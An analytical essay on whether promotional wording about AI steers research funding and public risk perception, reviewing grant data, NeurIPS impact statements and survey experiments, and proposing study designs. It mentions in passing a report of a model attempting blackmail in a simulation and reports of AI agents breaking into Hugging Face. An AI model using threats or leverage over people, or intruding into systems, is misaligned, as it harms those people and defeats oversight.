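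One could test whether benchmarks caused methods to narrow by comparing research areas that got access to the same chips at the same time but relied on leaderboards to different degrees. If methods narrowed equally in all of them, benchmarks were not the cause.

### How much goes to safety and trustworthiness

If funders' language steered money, more talk about trustworthy AI should have led to more grants for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* provides a rough check. It used abstracts to classify a random sample of 500 grants from the NSF's computer science directorate for fiscal years 2018 to 2022. About 10% to 15% of the money for AI went mainly to making systems more robust, interpretable, fair or protective of privacy. Robustness got about 6%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each.

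Officials seem to have praised trustworthy AI more readily than they funded it. National strategy documents named trustworthiness as a crucial goal in 2016 and again in 2019, but its overall share of funding showed no clear trend. The NSF's dedicated programs received about $20 million a year, out of nearly $800 million for AI.

But the sample was too small to rule out a modest increase. It included 100 grants a year, many of them not about AI. If 60 were about AI and 12% of those concerned trustworthiness, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points. It would be larger for shares of money, because grants differ in size. The period studied also ended before ChatGPT came out and before the government's most emphatic statements on the subject in 2023, so the sample is weak evidence about public grants today.

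A more recent figure comes from Silva and Oduro's collection of conference papers from 2020 to 2025, of which 3.1% were about AI safety. This can't be compared with the share of NSF money to show a decline, because Silva and Oduro counted most work on social bias as ethics, while the Federation of American Scientists counted fairness and privacy as part of trustworthiness. Neither figure shows what the right share would be. A small share could result from a belief that progress means performance, but it could also result from a lack of good methods for studying safety or from customers paying for capability.

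### The NeurIPS impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the social impact of their work, without telling them what to study. This requirement is the closest thing to a real-world test of whether a rule about writing changes anything besides the writing.

Hardly any of the famous papers that Birhane and colleagues read, all from before the rule, mentioned possible harm. Once a conference asks every author about social impact, more papers are bound to mention it. But authors can comply without telling readers anything useful, for instance by answering "N/A".

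The available evidence suggests that researchers' choices changed little. In Markus and colleagues' data, the share of AI papers that addressed a question about society showed no clear trend between 2014 and 2024. If the NeurIPS rule had moved many researchers toward such questions, the share should have risen after 2020. This test is crude because NeurIPS papers are only part of the literature and topic is only one kind of choice. Having to write about misuse might lead a team to withhold a model or remove faces from a dataset, but neither would show up in a count of research questions.

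A better test would compare NeurIPS with a similar conference that did not have the rule at the time:

effect = (N₂ − N₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

N₁ and N₂ are the shares of NeurIPS papers with some feature before and after the rule, such as a test for harm to particular groups. C₁ and C₂ are the same shares at the other conference. Suppose the share rose from 4% to 10% at NeurIPS and from 4% to 8% at the other conference. The rule could then account for two of the six percentage points, and the rest would reflect a change across the field. This might underestimate the effect, because many people submit to both conferences and could carry the habit from one to the other. The feature should come from the paper's methods, so that the impact statement isn't counted as evidence that the rule worked.

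Researchers could also compare the statements with a rule that changes rewards. NeurIPS later created a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks, which gave researchers credit for work that had rarely earned them much. Koch and colleagues welcomed the track but doubted that it would be enough, since poorer institutions still can't afford to build large datasets. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the NSF combine both approaches by asking applicants to explain how a project contributes to trustworthy AI and having reviewers favor projects that do. If the NSF required only the statement in some programs and combined it with the reviewers' preference in others, it could find out whether writing a statement has an effect without the reward.

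### Experiments that funders could run

An experiment could fairly easily settle whether promotional words win grants. A funder could take past proposals, have an editor prepare a neutral version of each without changing the facts, the plan or the applicant's record, and randomly assign one of the two versions to reviewers who have not seen the proposal before. The funder would need about 900 proposals in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 15% and 20%. The Novo Nordisk Foundation received about 1,700 a year in the period Peng and colleagues studied, so a little over one year's applications would be enough. Including AI proposals from several funders would show whether the results for science in general apply to AI.

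A similar experiment could give venture investors plain and promotional versions of the same startup's pitch. The results would be less conclusive unless the investors had to commit real money, because people praise pitches more readily than they fund them.

The effect on research priorities is harder to measure because it can take years to appear. A funder could test this by randomly sending universities one of two versions of a call for proposals, with the same budget and rules. One version would present AI as a proven success with a few remaining problems, and the other would describe the research problem and leave the choice of method open. Researchers could compare the topics and methods in the proposals, then check a few years later what the teams had studied, including the unfunded ones. If both versions led to the same research, the wording of calls would matter much less than its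 critics think. If the open version led to more varied research, funders could increase variety at very little cost by changing the wording.

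## Whether the wording changes how the public judges risk

The public's judgment of AI risk matters because people vote, buy AI products and live with the consequences when something goes wrong. If the word "progress" makes people less wary of a capability gain, companies can reduce public concern through wording alone. Researchers can test this with survey experiments, but many published experiments changed the facts along with the wording.

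If a report says that a model found 30 software flaws, adding the words "impressive progress" changes only the wording. But if the report also adds that hospitals can now protect patients' records better, readers learn something new, and we would expect their opinions to change. A change of content can therefore shift opinions without misleading anyone.

### Human-like language with the facts held constant

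The cleanest test of wording about AI is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). Anthropomorphic language has become more common in research abstracts. The researchers edited three published articles about language models and three about recommendation systems (software that suggests films or products), making a human-like and a plain version of each. The human-like version of one article stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version stated that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

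Between January and May 2026, 900 Americans without a background in computer science each read seven or eight pages of this material. Some read a different packet about AI's dangers, which included a paper on catastrophic risks and an Anthropic report on a model that tried blackmail in a simulation. The researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 people. Before and after reading, participants answered questions on five topics:

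- who is responsible when the use of AI causes harm
- whether people could lose control of AI
- whether AI will replace human workers, such as doctors and teachers
- how well safety testing works
- whether AI is good or bad for society overall

Several topics had more than one measure, so there were 13 outcomes in all. For each, Hou and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor:

BF₀₁ = p(data | no effect) / p(data | some effect)

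A factor of 8 means the answers were eight times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it made some difference. An ordinary significance test can't provide this kind of evidence for "no difference". The researchers called factors above 3 moderate evidence and factors above 10 strong evidence, and treated anything between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

With both technologies combined, the data favored no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with Bayes factors from 3.8 to 9.2. They were inconclusive on whether AI will teach children as well as human teachers do. For the question about AI's overall effect on society, the Bayes factor was 8.2, so someone who first thought a wording effect was as likely as not should end up about 89% confident that there was none.

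The dangers packet did change people's views. The table shows the average change after reading, on scales four points wide:

| Packet | AI is good for society | Safety testing works | People could lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
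| Recommendation systems, plain | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| AI's dangers | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

After people read the packet on AI's dangers, the Bayes factor in favor of a change in their answers was over 147,000 for society and 37 for safety testing. It was inconclusive for loss of control, but Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, and the questions on control had changed in between. The later questions described more extreme possibilities, such as people being unable to turn AI off, which probably explains why agreement fell in every group. It fell least among those who had read about AI's dangers, so the packet may well have raised their concern about control too.

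The strength of the evidence against an effect of human-like wording depends on how large an effect one expects. Hou and colleagues assumed a meaningful effect would be about an eighth of the scale. On that assumption, the results favored no effect on 7 of the 13 outcomes for language models and 10 of the 13 for recommendation systems. If one expects effects half as large, those counts drop to 2 and 3, and nearly all the other outcomes become inconclusive. The experiment is convincing evidence that a single session of reading human-like wording doesn't change opinions much, but it can't rule out a slight change.

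The study also can't show whether progress claims affect readers, because both versions of its language model packet contained them. Both included OpenAI's announcement of its o1-preview model, with a rise from 13% to 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, and both called the results a "significant advancement".

### Tense and hedging

Small changes in wording can affect other judgments. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, took 18 findings from psychology and medicine and worded each in three ways: as a general statement in the present tense ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". They asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees how broadly each finding applied, and collected 100 sets of answers from two chatbots.

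On a five-point scale, the past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower for breadth than the present-tense ones, and the hedged versions 0.30 lower. The past tense raised credibility ratings slightly, by 0.05 points, while hedging lowered them by 0.14. These averages include the chatbots' answers. Psychologists responded more strongly to the change of tense than laypeople did.

None of the findings was about AI, but release announcements use the same present tense. "The model solves unfamiliar puzzles" may suggest a broader ability than "the model solved unfamiliar puzzles", even if both sentences report the same score. That would affect the measurement step. Peters and colleagues did not ask whether readers would then see more danger or more benefit in the model.

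### Progress articles and risk articles

In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) compared articles that present AI as progress with articles that present it as a risk. In one experiment, 862 people in Germany read a news story about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. The progress version stressed the benefits and the chatbot's supporting role, while the risk version stressed uncertainty, possible harm and accountability. Some versions also described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, others described it as precise and objective, and the rest used neither description.

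The researchers report that the progress version raised trust by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.17 to 0.69). However, that figure applies only to readers who got no description of the chatbot's character. Adding the interaction terms from their statistical model gives the effect of the progress version for each group:

| Description of the chatbot | Trust | Credibility | Usefulness | Intention to use |
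|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +0.43 | +0.27 | +0.35 | +0.34 |
| Human-like | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Machine-like | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.26 | −0.19 |

Averaged over the three groups, the effect on trust is only about 0.14 points. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that the descriptions reassured people who had read about risks, while readers of the progress version didn't need it. That would explain the pattern, but it also means that a few words about a chatbot's precision cancelled the advantage of an article full of benefits.

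In the other experiment, 868 people read a progress or risk article about AI and labor shortages, reported their emotions, and then asked a chatbot about brain-computer interfaces. The article had no clear overall effect on trust in the chatbot (0.11 points, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.32). The researchers did find an indirect effect through fear, which they calculated as

indirect effect = a × b

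where a is the effect of the article on fear, and b is the change in trust that goes with one more point of fear. If the progress article lowered fear by 0.3 points and each point of fear went with 0.18 points less trust (made-up numbers), the result would be 0.054, which is what they found for trust. The interval ran from 0.017 to 0.098, so even the top of it is under a tenth of a point.

Random assignment supports a causal claim about how the article's wording affects fear (a), but not about how fear affects distrust of chatbots (b), because fear was not randomly assigned. Someone who is generally anxious may both report more fear and distrust chatbots, whatever the article said.

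Many participants may not have been paying attention. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer throughout more than one block of questions, but this would have removed about three quarters of the participants in each experiment, so they raised the limit to five blocks. They made the change after recruiting for the article experiment but before analyzing any data, so they probably didn't choose the rule to get a particular result. If many participants were clicking through without reading, the effects on attentive readers could be larger than those measured.

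Both experiments measured trust and willingness to use AI, not how likely people thought AI was to cause harm. A person can trust a chatbot's answers about health and still believe that more advanced AI could be dangerous.

An older US experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), measured support for developing, funding and banning AI. People who read a "social progress" text supported AI more than those who read one comparing AI to Pandora's box. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. The Pandora's box comparison is itself a warning of harm, so the two texts again gave readers different reasons as well as different wording.

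Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, did measure perceived risk. They gave 1,150 people in Germany a positive or negative newspaper article about robots that work alongside people in factories. The articles affected how risky, beneficial and valuable participants thought the robots were. They also affected how people weighed risks against benefits. After a negative article, the relationship was roughly

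V = −0.69R + 0.63B − 0.32RB

where V is the value people saw in the robots, R is the perceived risk and B the perceived benefit, all measured in standard deviations from the average. For someone who saw an average risk, one more unit of benefit added 0.63 to the robots' value. For someone who saw a risk one standard deviation above average, it added only 0.31. After a positive article, an extra unit of benefit added about 0.45 at any level of risk.

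This bears on the risk step because it suggests that a favorable article can lead people to count benefits in full even when they see a high risk. But the headline of the positive article on safety said that assembly robots reduce the danger of accidents. A reader who believes that and rates the robots as safer is responding to a factual claim. To attribute the effect to tone, Brauner and colleagues would need positive and negative articles that report the same accident figures.

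### Catastrophe headlines and present harms

Some critics worry that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts people from harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with short summaries about either existential risks, present harms or AI's benefits, or read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

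Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The results for present harms were mixed. Ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, the opposite of what distraction would produce, and by a less certain 0.12 points in the third. In the second, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the result was just short of significance after correction. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce this drop, and impact ratings were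 0.11 points higher.

Across the groups, people also thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence against a large and reliable distraction effect on people's stated worries. Participants could rate every danger highly, though, so distraction could still happen where people have to choose between dangers, as in a legislature with time for only one AI bill. The experiments also compared different topics rather than different descriptions of the same danger.

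A longer and more detailed argument can shift opinions further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard, after which the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. The audience's starting estimate was unusually high, as the median machine learning researcher in a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite put the chance of outcomes such as human extinction at 5%. Some people may also have adjusted their answers to fit in with the rest of the audience. Still, the event gave people arguments as well as wording, so it is unsurprising that many changed their minds.

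### Exaggerated science news

Exaggeration might make people distrust the messenger even if it doesn't change how they see AI. *The hype effect* describes an experiment in which 622 Americans each watched one of ten video segments about self-driving cars or AI in finance. The segments contained no hype, a little or a lot, and predicted good or bad outcomes.

Hype had little direct effect on how credible people found the scientists. The credibility of journalists and news sources depended more on viewers' attitudes to AI, their emotions and who had produced the video. Viewers who were more anxious rated everyone as less credible, but the researchers measured anxiety and did not assign it, as with fear in the German chatbot experiment.

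Only about 62 people saw each of the ten videos, so a modest effect in one topic could easily have gone undetected. The result also concerns trust in people who report on AI, so it doesn't show whether hype makes the technology seem safer, since a viewer could believe the scientist completely and come away either reassured or alarmed.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have compared descriptions of the same capability gain that differ only in whether they call it progress. Hou and colleagues kept the praise constant, and the experiments with "progress" articles changed the facts. The claim that the word itself makes the public less wary of risk is therefore untested.

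The effect could also go either way. "Progress" may make a new model sound beneficial, and so less threatening. But someone who fears powerful AI may hear that the danger has arrived sooner than expected. If half the readers become calmer and the other half more worried, the average will hardly change even though the word affected everyone. Researchers should therefore ask about attitudes to AI beforehand and compare the groups. (In the German experiments, people with more knowledge, use and approval of AI trusted it more, but the progress articles affected them about as much as anyone else.)

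A good design would use four versions of a short news item about a model that finds software flaws:

| | Score only | Score and a warning that criminals could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | Version A | Version B |
| "A major step forward" | Version C | Version D |

Comparing A with C would isolate the praise, and comparing A with B would isolate the warning. Researchers could then see how large an effect the words have next to that of a relevant fact. They could also calculate

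(D − B) − (C − A)

where each letter is the average risk rating for that version. A negative result would mean that praise lowers perceived risk more when a warning is present, so that it partly drowns out the warning. This would be the most worrying outcome, because companies do publish warnings alongside their praise.

Participants should rate the model's ability, its likely benefits and the chance of serious harm separately, since a single question about "support for AI" would mix all three. Researchers would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of praise as small as a tenth of a standard deviation, and about 12,500 to detect an equally small value of the combined formula. Samples of several thousand are practical. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement* (2026), for example, describes experimental surveys of 8,255 US adults on ways of talking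 about AI.

### Opinion polls

Polls show that many Americans were already uneasy about AI before the record scores of late 2026. *The guarded engagement loop*, an article from June 2026, summarizes surveys in which many people were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. In a study by Bentley University and Gallup, more Americans considered AI harmful than beneficial. The Stanford AI Index reported that confidence in AI companies' ability to protect personal data fell from 50% in 2023 to 47% in 2024, a small change on a narrow question.

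These surveys don't show whether worry rose or fell during 2026, while companies were repeatedly announcing capability gains. To find out, researchers would need to ask similar samples the same question before and after that period.

Even a clear rise in public worry would not show that wording caused it. Suppose 50% of 1,000 people say they are worried one year, and 56% of a different 1,000 say so the next. The margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 points, so the rise is probably real. But the models will also have become more capable, more people will have used them, and the news will have changed. In 2026, reports of AI agents breaking into Hugging Face or of weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet could have worried people who never saw a release announcement.

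Comparing people within one poll doesn't show whether enthusiastic technology news makes readers less worried about AI. If its readers are less worried than others, the articles may have reassured them, or people who like AI may choose such articles.

Polls are more useful for showing why perceptions of risk matter. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analyzed a representative US survey from 2023 and found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development or banning some systems. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support these measures. These are correlations, but they suggest that wording could affect policy if it changed how risky AI seems.

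### Repeated exposure

Most people read about AI many times a year, while nearly all these experiments gave them one text or one sitting. Suppose an article changes a reader's worry by d points, and a share r of the accumulated effect remains when the next article arrives. After n articles, the total effect is

d(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If one article shifts a reader's view by 0.02 points, an experiment the size of Hou and colleagues' would almost certainly fail to detect it. If half the accumulated effect fades before each new article, the total never exceeds 0.04 points. But if 95% remains each time, the total approaches 0.4 points, which is as large as the change in views of AI's effect on society after the dangers packet. A tiny effect from a single reading could therefore add up to a large effect over a year or to almost none.

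Earlier exposure also makes the effect of a single reading harder to interpret. About 89% of the participants in Hou and colleagues' experiment had used a chatbot, and most had probably heard people talk about what AI "thinks" long before the study. If such language had already changed their views, reading a few more pages of it might have no further effect, and a few pages of plain prose might not be enough to reverse the change.

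Researchers could measure the effect of repetition by sending volunteers a weekly digest of real AI news for three months. One group would get plain wording, and another would get the same facts in promotional wording. The researchers could ask about risk every few weeks, and again a month after the last issue to see whether any difference lasts. A third group should get the two kinds of wording in alternate weeks, because few people hear about AI only from its admirers or only from its critics.
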